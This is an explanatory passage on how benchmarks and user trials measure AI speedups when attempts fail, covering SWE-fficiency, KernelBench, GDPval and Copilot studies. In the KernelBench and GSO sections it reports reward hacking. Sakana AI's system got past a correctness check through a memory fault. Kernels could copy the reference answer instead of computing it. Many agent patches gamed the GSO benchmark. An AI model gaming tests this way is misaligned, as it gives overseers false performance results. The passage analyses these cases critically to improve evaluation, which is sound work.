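*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) also treats a failed patch as unchanged code, but the consequences are very different. It scores each of 498 tasks by the agent's speedup divided by the expert's. A patch that is empty or fails the tests gets 1 / (expert's speedup), with a minimum of 0.001. The benchmark's score is the harmonic mean of these ratios.

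In a harmonic mean, each task adds the reciprocal of its ratio to the denominator. A task where the agent matches the expert adds 1, while a failure adds the expert's speedup, up to 1,000. If an agent matches the expert on 497 tasks and fails one that the expert made 1,000 times faster, its score is 498 / (497 + 1,000) = 0.33.

That figure is right for a user whose workloads would all take one second after the expert's edits. The failed workload still takes 1,000 seconds, more than the others combined. But few users have workloads like this, where the jobs the expert sped up most were also the longest to begin with.

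Ma and colleagues prefer a ratio to a success percentage because it still rewards agents once they surpass experts, but the harmonic mean makes this reward very small. Compared with a patch that matches the expert's speed, one twice as fast lowers the denominator by 0.5, and no patch can lower it by more than 1. Ma and colleagues introduced the minimum of 0.001 to stop near-zero ratios from dominating the score, but Chen and colleagues found that they still do. For the eight systems they compared, the worst ten tasks supplied 58.5% to 82.8% of the denominator.

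As a check, Chen and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2. The table shows the results for four models alongside the outcomes Ma and colleagues report.

| Model | Patches that fail tests | Patches faster than the expert's | Official score | Score with minimum 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% | 43% | 0.225 | 0.904 |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 46% | 0.157 | 0.867 |
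| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 52% | 0.148 | 0.944 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 47% | 0.102 | 0.888 |

GPT-5.2 broke fewer programs than GPT-5 and beat the expert more often, but it has a lower official score. Raising the minimum reverses their order and changes six of the eight ranks. On GSO, GPT-5.2 ranks second and GPT-5 seventh among the same eight systems.

One task accounted for a third of the denominator in Claude Opus 4.5's score. Matching the expert on that task would have raised the score from 0.225 to about 0.34, nearly the 0.348 that LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page listed for MiniMax M3 in June 2026.

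### Programs that pass a weak check

All of these rules depend on the test that decides which programs are correct. An incorrect program that passes can inflate the average speedup as well as the number of successes, because a program that skips part of the work can be extremely fast. Suppose seven of ten programs are correct, with speedups of 1.5, and the other three skip work and run 50 times as fast as the originals. The arithmetic mean speedup of the passing programs is about 16 if the test misses those three and 1.5 if it catches them. Catching them changes the share of programs counted as correct and faster much less, from 100% to 70%, and the median speedup of the passing programs stays at 1.5.

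KernelBench had this problem. In the talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, computer scientist Daniel Kang said that 31% of the kernels from the company Sakana AI that KernelBench had graded correct were wrong. The figure comes from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which Kang co-wrote. The paper makes a slightly different claim, that the benchmark overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31% "in absolute terms", meaning 31 percentage points. If 80% had passed the original check, only 49% would be correct, and 39% of the passing kernels would be wrong. The two claims agree only if every re-examined kernel had passed the original check.

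KernelBench compared outputs on five random inputs, changing the numbers but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory. On some tasks the numbers hardly affected the output. For example, one task averages values that always add up to 1, so the answer is the same for any input. Zhu and colleagues sampled three kernels for each of 100 basic tasks and had the model o3-mini look for flaws and write tests to expose them. They checked these tests by hand and ran them on all the kernels. One kernel that had passed read uninitialised memory whenever it ran more threads than there were values to process.

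Part of the 31% is open to dispute, because KernelBench specifies the exact inputs each kernel must handle. A kernel that fails only on other shapes meets that specification, though it would still be dangerous to put in a shared library.

Sakana AI's claimed speedups had a more serious fault. In February 2025 the company reported that its system had optimised 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52, and had made some operations at least 50 times faster. That median covers only the successes. If the other 64 tasks were counted as a speedup of 1, the overall median would fall to a value that only a third of the 186 successes are below.

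The company then found that its system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. In a statement in the news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, it apologised and said it had tightened its tests and begun revising the paper and its results. The original speedups are therefore not reliable measurements. Zhu and colleagues explain how such an exploit can work. KernelBench ran the reference program first, in the same process, so a generated program could find the right answer in memory and copy it, which is faster than computing it. KernelBench's developers later made the tests more robust. Their list of tricks in Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* includes kernels that do nothing.

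A demanding speed threshold does not reliably remove such programs, because a kernel that copies the answer would easily pass even the highest one. It can remove cruder tricks. On GSO, Shetty and Jain (2025) had GPT-5 compare patches with the experts' and judge whether they gamed the benchmark. On average, 18% of attempts did so and still passed the correctness tests. The share fell as the speed threshold rose, because most of the tricks were too crude to match the experts' speed.

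### Keeping the original program

One argument for averaging speedup over only the working programs is that a failure does little harm, because a developer who receives a broken program can throw it away and keep the old one. Developers can often do this, since optimisation starts from working code and its owner usually has tests.

But a developer who keeps the old program also keeps its old speed, so the developer's average must include a speedup of 1 for every discarded program. In the first example, the bold agent's user gets a harmonic mean of 1.64, not 4.62. The success-only average measures only how much faster a program is likely to be once it has passed.

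The same developer would also discard a correct program that turned out to be slower, so each task should count as 1 or the measured speedup, whichever is larger. *AscendGYM* (2026), on kernels for Huawei's AI chips, follows this rule by keeping the reference program where the agent finds no improvement. FormulaCode and SWE-fficiency follow it only for wrong programs. In FormulaCode, a correct patch that halves a program's speed scores 0.5, which is lower than the score of 1 for a patch that breaks the program.

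A failed attempt also uses resources, even if its output is discarded. Suppose a job takes 10 hours, and an attempt to optimise it, including testing, costs as much as one hour of computing. Half the time the attempt doubles the speed, and otherwise it fails and the original program stays in use. If the job runs once, the average total is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 8.5 hours, an effective speedup of 1.18. If it runs every day for years, the cost of the attempt is spread over many runs and the speedup approaches 10 / 7.5 = 1.33. Averaging only the successes gives a speedup of 2 in both cases.

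The defence fails if the developer's tests miss the error. A developer who relied on KernelBench's original check would have kept some wrong kernels, and the harm from using a wrong result can far outweigh any time saved. The defence also fails when there is no working program to fall back on, because somebody then has to do the failed work by hand.

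## GDPval: how much faster than an expert once failures are redone

When a language model fails at office work, a professional whose time has a known price usually does the work instead. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval makes it possible to estimate that cost. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The speed analysis covers 220 of these tasks, which took an expert an average of 404 minutes each.

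These tasks have no answer key. Another expert in the same occupation compares the model's work with the human expert's, without being told which is which, and picks the better one. The model's *win rate* serves as its success rate. Work that loses is closer to a terminal failure than to a timeout, because the model finished and submitted it.

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (September 2025) reported that leading models were roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. The speed figure is a *naive ratio*, the expert's average time divided by the model's average time over all runs, whether or not the output is any good. By this measure, a program that returned a blank page after one second would be 24,240 times faster than an expert. The average agent costs in Agents' Last Exam also cover all runs, regardless of success.

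OpenAI acknowledged that these figures leave out human oversight, iteration and the work of putting the results to use. The speed ratio does correctly compare how long someone waits for a draft. GPT-5 produces one in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times faster than an expert.

### Checking and redoing

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculate how long the work takes when an expert checks the model's output and redoes whatever isn't good enough. Let M be the model's time, R the time to review its output, H the expert's time to do the task alone, and w the win rate. Reviews took 109 minutes on average. If the expert tries the model once and then does the failed tasks personally, the expected time is

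T₁ = M + R + (1 − w) × H.

For GPT-5, with a win rate of 39.0%, the total time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes. The expert alone takes 404 minutes, so the speedup is 404 / 360 = 1.12.

The expert could instead ask the model again after a failure, up to n times, before taking over. The second attempt happens only if the first failed, which has a probability of 1 − w, the third only if the first two failed, and so on. Adding up these terms gives

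Tₙ = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) / w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H.

With no limit on retries, the last term is zero and the expected time is (M + R) / w. For GPT-5 that is 113.5 / 0.39 = 291 minutes, a speedup of 1.39.

| Model | Win rate | Naive speedup | Try once, then redo | Retry without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
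| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

Both corrections exactly reverse the naive ranking. GPT-4o is the fastest of the four models, but an expert who used it would take longer than one who worked alone. It is also 5,172 times cheaper than an expert by the naive ratio, but retrying it without limit costs almost twice as much as hiring the expert. The comparison leaves out Claude Opus 4.1, which had the best win rate in the study, because GDPval had no cost estimates for other companies' models.

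The reversal under unlimited retrying depends on how long reviews take. If an expert could recognise good work instantly, the speedup would be the naive ratio multiplied by the win rate: 57 for o3, 54 for o4-mini, 41 for GPT-4o and 35 for GPT-5. GPT-5 would then be last, but it overtakes GPT-4o once a review takes more than about 18 seconds. A fast, unreliable model can therefore be a good choice when an automatic test can check the work, but a poor one when a professional has to read every attempt.

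### Break-even and ceiling

Trying the model once saves time if M + R is less than w × H, so the break-even win rate is

w = (M + R) / H.

For GPT-5 this is 113.5 / 404, or 28%. GPT-4o's win rate is less than half of what it would need, while o4-mini's is barely enough. The number of retries doesn't change the threshold, because the time saved over working alone can be written as

H − Tₙ = (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) × (H − (M + R) / w).

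The first factor is always positive and grows with n, so retrying increases the gain or loss from a single attempt. The average gain for GPT-5 rises from 44 minutes to 113, while the average loss for GPT-4o rises from 60 minutes to 478.

An expert would still need to check the work of a model that won every time. At GPT-5's speed, each task would then take 113.5 minutes, which limits the speedup to about 3.6 times. An infinitely fast model would raise the limit only to 3.7 times.

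Model speed also matters very little below that ceiling. Making GPT-5 ten times faster would raise its naive ratio from 90 to 900, but its try-once speedup only from 1.12 to 1.14. Raising its win rate by ten percentage points instead would bring the speedup to 1.26. Each percentage point saves about 4 minutes of redoing, nearly as long as GPT-5's whole running time.

These figures are sensitive to the expert's time, which the experts reported themselves and other professionals checked. A summary table in the study gives an average of 9.49 hours (569 minutes) for the same 220 tasks, instead of 404 minutes. With that average and the same review time, the break-even rate falls to 20% and GPT-5's try-once speedup rises to 1.24.

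### Win rates in 2026

Win rates have risen a lot since the study. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates include ties, where the grader judged the model's work as good as the expert's.

The result depends on whether ties count as wins. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons but clearly won only 49.8%. For GPT-5 the two rates were closer, at 38.8% and 35.5%. Patwardhan and colleagues define w as the share of wins, although their 39.0% for GPT-5 is nearer to the rate with ties. Including ties seems right, since an expert has no reason to redo work that is as good as their own. Anyone repeating the calculation needs to know which rate they have, because the public leaderboard reports both and Epoch AI, a research group that republishes its results,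 shows wins alone by default.

The table below is calculated from the new win rates and the 2025 averages for expert time and review time. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI gives a naive speedup of more than 11, which implies a model time of at most 37 minutes, so the table uses 37. The GPT-5.5 rows use the times of the two earlier models.

| Model and success rate | Model time | Try once, then redo | Retry without limit |
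|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, clear wins (49.8%) | 37 min | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.2, wins or ties (70.9%) | 37 min | 1.53 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.5, wins or ties (84.9%) | 37 min | 1.95 | 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5, wins or ties (84.9%) | 4.5 min | 2.32 | 3.02 |

The ranking also reverses for GPT-5.2. Its naive ratio of 11 makes it look eight times slower than GPT-5, but it saves the expert much more time than GPT-5 does when ties are counted.

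Review is now the largest part of the total. In the last row, an expert who tries GPT-5.5 once spends an average of 174 minutes per task, including 109 minutes reviewing the model's work and 61 minutes redoing failures. Halving the review time would raise the speedup from 2.3 to 3.4.

More recent results are harder to use because they don't give the chance that a model's work will match an expert's. The table of professional benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) replaces the win rate with Elo ratings, which use comparisons between pairs of models to place them all on a common scale. The ratings come from GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation of the benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

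They can still show a trade-off between effort and quality. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task while GPT-5.6 Sol took 45, but Astra's rating was about 45 points lower. By the usual Elo formula, Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol. Fewer turns may well mean less waiting, but at GPT-5's speed, halving the model's time would save only about 2 minutes per task. A drop of 0.6 percentage points in the win rate against experts would cancel that saving.

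### Cost-of-pass

The expression for unlimited retrying, (M + R) / w, is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose the same quantity in dollars as a general measure for language models. If C is the average cost of an attempt at a problem and p the probability that it gives a correct answer, then

cost-of-pass = C / p.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. At p = 0.25, the user needs four attempts on average and spends time on each one.

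Numerical optimisation has an older form of the measure, called *expected running time*. Hansen and colleagues derive its formula from a program that restarts after every failure. The formula has separate terms for successful and failed attempts, whereas C averages over both, but the two give the same result.

Erol and colleagues count the model's token costs and charges for other services, but not the time a person spends checking the answers. That suits their test problems, which have known solutions. On GDPval, their method would put GPT-5's cost at about $2 per success. Including the average $86 cost of reviewing each attempt raises that to about $222.

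In OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (July 2026), finance chief Sarah Friar recommended that businesses use cost per success, including the cost of employees' time, human review, retries and rework. A company that uses this measure also has to decide how to handle tasks that still fail. The $222 for GPT-5 applies if retrying eventually completes every task. If an expert takes over after one failed attempt, the average is $307 per task, compared with $361 for an expert working alone.

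### Tasks the model can never do

Cost-of-pass is correctly infinite for a problem the model cannot solve, but an average can hide this. Suppose a model succeeds 78% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 39%, the same as GPT-5's. The formula for unlimited retrying gives 291 minutes per task, but an expert who kept retrying would never finish half of the tasks.

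Having an expert take over after failed attempts keeps the time finite, but the speedup then depends heavily on how many attempts the model gets first. The table shows the speedup, calculated with GPT-5's times, for two models with the same average win rate.

| Attempts before the expert takes over | 39% on every task | 78% on half, 0% on half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
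| 3 | 1.28 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1.34 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 0.48 |

The two models are equal with a single attempt, because the expected amount of redoing depends only on the average success rate. They differ when a failed task is retried. If the second model fails once, there is an 82% chance the task is one it can never do, so its next attempt has only a 14% chance of success. That is well below the break-even rate of 28%, so the expert should take over after the first failure.

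Retrying can also waste time when every task is possible. If a model wins 60% of the time on half of its tasks and 18% on the rest, its average win rate is again 39%. Retrying until it wins takes an average of 189 minutes per task on the easier half and 631 on the harder half, or 410 overall. That is slightly longer than the expert needs alone, yet the formula gives a speedup of 1.39 when it uses the average win rate.

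The formulas in *GDPval* include a separate win rate for each task, but the published speedups use the overall averages. The tasks differ in difficulty. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks and 48% on presentations. Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates were highest for tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

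The second pattern also affects the try-once figure. If long tasks fail more often, the failures take longer to redo than an average task. Suppose half the tasks take 104 minutes and have a 60% win rate, and the other half take 704 minutes and have an 18% win rate. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but redoing the failures takes 309 minutes per task instead of 246, so the speedup falls from 1.12 to 0.96. For this reason, the published 1.12 for GPT-5 is probably somewhat too high.

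Calculating the speedup separately for each task would be better, but it requires many attempts per task. GDPval sampled each model three times per task and had three experts grade every sample. A model with a true win rate of 39% on a task would lose all three attempts 23% of the time even if the graders were never wrong, so three losses are weak evidence that the task is impossible for it.

Erol and colleagues instead keep the cost finite by taking, for each problem, the lower of the model's cost-of-pass and the price of a human expert, whom they assume to be almost always right. They then average over problems. The table gives some of their results for models from 2024.

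| Model | Two-digit addition | AIME 2024, a mathematics contest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $0.000054 | $14.67 |
| o1 | $0.019 | $2.85 |

GPT-4o mini is about 350 times cheaper on the sums, but five times as expensive on the contest problems, where an expert has to supply more of the answers.

Choosing the faster option for each task assumes that the user knows in advance which is faster. In the example with impossible tasks, such a user would send half of the tasks straight to the expert and average 275 minutes, a speedup of 1.47. A user who has to discover the impossible tasks by trying them gets a speedup of at most 1.12. Knowing which tasks a model does poorly, such as plain-text tasks for Claude Opus 4.1, can therefore save more time than retrying.

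### What counts as a failure

The corrected speedups assume that somebody must redo the task from scratch whenever the model loses to an expert. This is often too strict. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of the GPT-5 outputs that had lost, and they most often rated the work acceptable but weaker than the expert's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in another 23% the rater judged the model's work better than the expert's.

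If an expert redid only the bad and catastrophic outputs, GPT-5 would succeed on 82% of tasks and its try-once speedup would be about 2.2. As a corrected figure, 2.2 is probably too high, because the second round of ratings covered only losses. Two human graders agreed only 71% of the time, so some of GPT-5's wins would presumably have become losses if rated again.

GDPval also lists ways its calculation is unfair to models. An expert who sees what went wrong can rewrite the instructions, so later attempts may succeed more often, and reviewing gets faster with practice. The calculation also assumes that the expert's own work needs no review and is always good enough. Repairing a flawed draft may also be quicker than starting again. If repairs took half as long as the full task, GPT-5's try-once speedup would be 1.71.

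Other omissions favour the models. The formulas assume that the reviewer catches every failure, and they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Roughly 3% of the losing outputs were catastrophic, or about 1.8% of everything GPT-5 produced. If a reviewer misses one in ten of those, a catastrophic mistake gets through in about one task in 550. Trying GPT-5 once saves $54 per task on average, so the saving disappears if a missed mistake costs more than about $30,000. A mistake in a sales presentation may be unlikely to cost that much, but one in medical or legal work could.

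The 109-minute review time is a proxy, based on how long graders took when they first judged a task they had not written, with at least two pieces of work to compare. Someone who knows the assignment and has only one draft to read might be faster, but would have no expert's version to help them notice what is missing. Patwardhan and colleagues combined these grading times with experts' estimates of their own working time and the models' logged response times. They did not time anyone doing a task with a model's help, which would require a trial of people working with and without AI.

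## GitHub Copilot trials: timing only the people who finished

A trial can measure the benefit of an AI tool more directly than GDPval does, by giving the tool to a random half of a group and timing everyone on the same task. But some people never finish, and when only finishers' times are averaged, the people who finished with the tool may differ from those who finished without it.

An early trial tested GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, in May and June 2022. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, reported that developers with Copilot completed a task 55.8% faster. At that time, Copilot suggested lines and functions as the developer typed, so the figure does not measure what the coding agents of 2026 can do.

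### The 55.8% figure

Peng and colleagues recruited 95 professional programmers through the freelancing website Upwork and randomly assigned 45 to work with Copilot and 50 without it. Each had to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and timing ended when the program first passed all twelve tests. Developers earned $160 for finishing within 30 minutes, and the pay fell in steps to $20 for anything over 150 minutes. Those who did not finish earned less.

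Among the people who finished, the average time was 71.17 minutes with Copilot and 160.89 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

The paper's statement that "thirty-five developers from both the treated and control groups" finished could mean 35 in total or 35 in each group. Its other results point to 35 in each. The paper reports a success rate 7 percentage points higher with Copilot. With 35 finishers in each group, the rates are 78% and 70%, a gap of 7.8 points. With 35 in total, the closest possible gaps are 6.0 and 10.2 points. The p-values in the paper's regression table also imply that the regression covers about 64 developers, which rules out a total of 35. So about 10 developers with Copilot and 15 without it never finished.

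The difference in success rates was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from −11 to 25 percentage points. Peng and colleagues also report that four developers, all in the control group, took more than 300 minutes, and that the results hold without them. Excluding those four does reduce the time saving to at most 50%, because the other 31 control finishers averaged at most 143 minutes. A five-hour limit would have removed the same four people from the average.

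Counting the developers who did not finish changes the result more. If each is assigned an eight-hour working day, the average time is 162 minutes with Copilot and 257 without, a reduction of 37%. Assigning a longer time would shrink the reduction further, but never below 26%. Copilot has the lower average under any such rule because its group had shorter completion times and a higher success rate.

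### Why the finishers may differ

Random assignment made the original groups of 45 and 50 similar in skill, apart from chance differences, but it did not ensure that the 35 finishers in each group were similar. Those who finished with Copilot may include weaker programmers who would have given up without it. The pay scale gave slow developers little reason to continue, since the reward stopped at $20. Human times used as a baseline for AI have the same weakness when they leave out people who gave up.

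Two groups can have similar success rates even if their finishers are not comparable. If a tool enabled a tenth of developers to finish and led another tenth to give up, the success rates would be equal but the finishers would be different people.

Comparing times only among the people who finished is another case of truncation by death. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains that the difference between the survivors in two treatment groups need not be the treatment's effect on either set of survivors. Trial statisticians therefore sort people by whether they would survive under each treatment, which gives four groups called *principal strata*.

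| Group | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Always-finishers | Finish | Finish |
| Finish only with the tool | Finish | Do not finish |
| Finish only without it | Do not finish | Finish |
| Never-finishers | Do not finish | Do not finish |

Only always-finishers have a completion time both with and without the tool, so they are the only group for whom we can say how many minutes it saves. According to *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016), James Robins proposed in 1986 to estimate the effect in the corresponding group of patients, and Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin later coined the term "principal strata."

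*Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) distinguishes censored outcomes, which exist but were not recorded, from truncated outcomes, which are undefined. The completion time of an unfinished task can be either. A developer who quits after two hours might have finished in three, in which case the time is censored, or might never have finished, in which case it is truncated.

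### A tool that helps everyone

Suppose 100 programmers work without a tool and 100 similar programmers use it, all with a 120-minute limit. The table shows how long each kind of programmer would need without the limit.

| Programmers | Number in each arm | Minutes without the tool | Minutes with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 60 | 45 |
| Average | 30 | 150 | 100 |
| Weak | 20 | 300 | 200 |

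The tool makes everyone at least 25% faster. Without it, only the strong programmers finish in time, and their mean time is 60 minutes. With it, the average programmers finish too, so the finishers' mean time rises to (50 × 45 + 30 × 100) / 80 = 65.6 minutes. Someone who timed only the finishers would conclude that the tool slows people down.

The always-finishers are the strong programmers, who save 15 minutes each. The restricted mean, which counts each unfinished task as 120 minutes, falls from 90 minutes to 76.5. This drop also includes the benefit to the average programmers, who are not always-finishers.

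The error can also make a useless tool look good. Suppose strong programmers need 60 minutes with or without the tool. The average programmers finish in 110 minutes without it, but with it they hit dead ends and give up. The finishers' average time falls from 78.75 minutes to 60, an apparent saving of 24%.

The effect among always-finishers also depends on the time limit. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) notes that the corresponding group of patients can change as a study goes on, because some die later than others. In the first example, raising the limit to 180 minutes makes the average programmers always-finishers too, so the average saving in the group rises from 15 minutes to 28, although the tool and the programmers are the same.

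### Limits on the effect of selection

When each person works under only one condition, identifying the always-finishers requires strong assumptions. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* makes this point about always-survivors. An analyst can still calculate *bounds*, the smallest and largest effects that fit the data. *A unified framework for bounding causal effects* (2024) develops bounds for always-survivors and other groups.

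We can roughly bound Copilot's effect on speed from the published figures if we assume that Copilot never stopped anyone from finishing. Everyone who finished without it would then also have finished with it, so these always-finishers make up about 70% of all developers. Since 78% finished with Copilot, about 90% of those finishers were always-finishers. Even if the other 10% had finished instantly, the always-finishers would have averaged 71.17 / 0.9 = 79 minutes with Copilot, which is 51% below the control group's 161 minutes.

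This kind of selection therefore explains little of the measured difference, although the bound does not account for chance variation, which is substantial with 35 people in each group. If Copilot did stop some developers from finishing, the range of possible effects would be much wider.

### Five strategies from drug trials

Drug regulators have a standard way to decide what a trial should measure when patients die, stop treatment or switch to another drug. It comes from the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1), a guideline from ICH, an international council that harmonises the technical requirements for medicines. The guideline calls these events *intercurrent events* and describes five strategies for handling them. Researchers should choose a strategy for each kind of event before the trial begins. All five strategies have counterparts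 in trials of task time.

| Strategy | In a drug trial | In a trial of task time |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the outcome whether or not the event happened | Keep the time of someone who had the tool but did not use it |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome if the event had not happened | Treat people who quit as right-censored and estimate when they would have finished |
| Composite | Make the event part of the outcome | Count unfinished work at the limit, or with a penalty as in PAR-k |
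| While on treatment | Use measurements up to the event | Report tests passed or time spent before stopping |
| Principal stratum | Estimate the effect in people who would not have the event | Estimate the time saved by always-finishers |

The list does not include a plain average over finishers. ICH warns against subsets based on what actually happened to patients, because they mix the effect of the treatment with differences between the patients. ICH accepts that a drug's effect on survivors may be of interest, but considers it inappropriate to use the survivors' average as the only summary when the drug also saves lives.

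A trial can use different strategies for different events. In the 2022 Copilot trial, five developers assigned to Copilot started without it because they had not finished signing up. Keeping them in the Copilot group would follow the treatment policy strategy and measure the effect of offering the tool. That strategy does not work for people who never finish, because they have no completion time.

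The hypothetical strategy supplies a time, but the imagined situation has to make sense. ICH doubts the value of asking how patients would have done if they had continued a drug they could not tolerate, since the intolerance may itself show that they could not have done well. Similarly, when a programmer gives up, it may be a sign that more time would not have helped. A session that ends at its time limit is different, because ICH treats the planned end of a study as a source of missing data, not as an intercurrent event.

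The composite strategy needs no guess about what would have happened, but *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) points out that it mixes the effect on survival with the effect on the outcome. A restricted mean can fall because people work faster, because more of them finish, or both, so readers also need the completion rates. For the principal stratum strategy, ICH recommends stating what share of patients belong to the stratum. In a programming trial, readers need that share to know whether a saving of 15 minutes applies to half of all programmers or to a twentieth.

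### Ten students and the one task they all finished

In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*, Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues (2025) largely avoided the problem by limiting which times they compared. Ten students each added two similar features to an existing web application, the first without Copilot and the second with it. They had 30 minutes for each feature, which consisted of three tasks to be done in order.

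The researchers compared times only on Task 1, which they describe as the only task everyone completed. It took an average of 837 seconds with Copilot and 1,286 without, a reduction of 35%. This is like comparing agents only on the tasks they all solved. The same ten people appear in both averages, so the comparison does not depend on who finished.

Shihab and colleagues included the later tasks by counting how many of a feature's 13 tests each student passed. Students passed an average of 6.3 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without. This outcome can be measured for every student, whether or not they finished, and matches the while-on-treatment strategy.

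The two results are not quite consistent. Task 1 had four tests, so everyone who completed it should have passed at least four. But without Copilot, the number of tests passed had a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 1.87, which is possible only if some students passed fewer than four. Later edits may have broken working code, or some students may not have fully completed Task 1.

The order of the sessions is a larger weakness. Every student worked without Copilot first, so some of the improvement may come from knowing the application better the second time. The researchers chose this order to see how students programmed before Copilot could influence them. They also varied which feature came first, which balances the difficulty of the features but not the effect of practice.

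### When half the users do not finish

Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) had many more unfinished runs in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*. They asked 18 people, most of them data journalists, to each reproduce three newspaper maps, using a different tool for each map. One tool was cartokit, which writes code as the user adjusts the map through menus and sliders. Another was a version of cartokit that also accepts written instructions, and the third was Copilot's web interface, running GPT-5. Participants had 30 minutes for each map and could give up at any time.

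Everyone finished with both versions of cartokit. The median time was 5 minutes 17 seconds with the original and 7 minutes 11 seconds with the other version. With Copilot, nine people finished, six gave up and three ran out of time. Ziegler and colleagues used a Kaplan-Meier estimate and reported a median of more than 30 minutes for Copilot, with a confidence interval starting at 24 minutes 25 seconds.

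A median over the nine finishers would necessarily have been under 30 minutes, because nobody could finish later than that. It would have been the fifth-fastest time, by which only 28% of the 18 participants had finished. The nine people who didn't finish would not have affected it.

The estimate in effect counts the six who gave up as unfinished for the full 30 minutes. If all six had quit before anyone finished, censoring them when they quit would have left 12 people, nine of whom finished, and raised the estimated chance of finishing within 30 minutes from 50% to 75%. Censoring them this way assumes that the people who gave up would have been as likely to finish, if they had kept going, as those who continued.

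Each participant used every tool, so this study can identify its always-finishers, which the 2022 trial could not. They are the nine who finished with Copilot, since everyone finished with cartokit. The other nine finished only without Copilot. Comparing times among the always-finishers would be fair except that the maps differed, but it would leave out the people who did worst with Copilot. Ziegler and colleagues kept all 18 in their analysis of each person's difference in time, and estimated that the median participant was 19 minutes 47 seconds faster with the original cartokit than with Copilot.

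The sessions began in August 2025, and coding agents have since improved. In July 2026 the researchers gave the same three maps to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It completed two unaided, in 6 minutes 36 seconds and 11 minutes 30 seconds, and the third in 20 minutes 36 seconds after a researcher guided it through a fix. The two unaided runs averaged about 9 minutes, and all three runs averaged about 13.

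### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) applied the ICH guideline directly. In this trial, 77 novices had access to language models and the internet, and 76 had access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they attempted five laboratory tasks, such as keeping human cells alive and growing, and could try each task as often as they liked.

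The main outcome was the share of people who completed three core tasks, which was 5.2% with the models and 6.6% without. The researchers chose a success rate, so every participant had an outcome, including the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis counted those 25 as not having completed the tasks.

Hong and colleagues chose the hypothetical strategy with right-censoring for time to success. They plotted Kaplan-Meier curves and reported restricted means. In cell culture, the restricted mean time to success, up to 53 days, was 33.3 days with the models and 39.3 without, a difference of 6.0 days (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 11.1). The success rates were 68.8% with the models and 55.3% without.

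These averages include people who never succeeded. If nobody was censored before the end, they imply that successful participants took about 24 days with the models and 28 without. Timing only the finishers would then have shown a saving of about 4 days instead of 6, because it ignores the higher success rate with the models.

Unlike the success rates, the estimate of 6 days assumes that people who left would have progressed like those who stayed. Some may have left because they were struggling, but this probably did not favour either group much, because 12 people in the internet group and 13 in the other left early or missed too many sessions.

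A restricted mean is not very informative when almost everyone fails. Fewer than a fifth of participants succeeded at molecular cloning, the assembly of DNA fragments. The restricted means were 42.2 days with the models and 41.8 without, both close to the 44.4-day limit because participants who did not finish were counted at the limit. To detect differences in partial progress, Hong and colleagues also recorded the furthest step each person reached in a task. People with the models tended to get further, even in tasks they did not finish more often.

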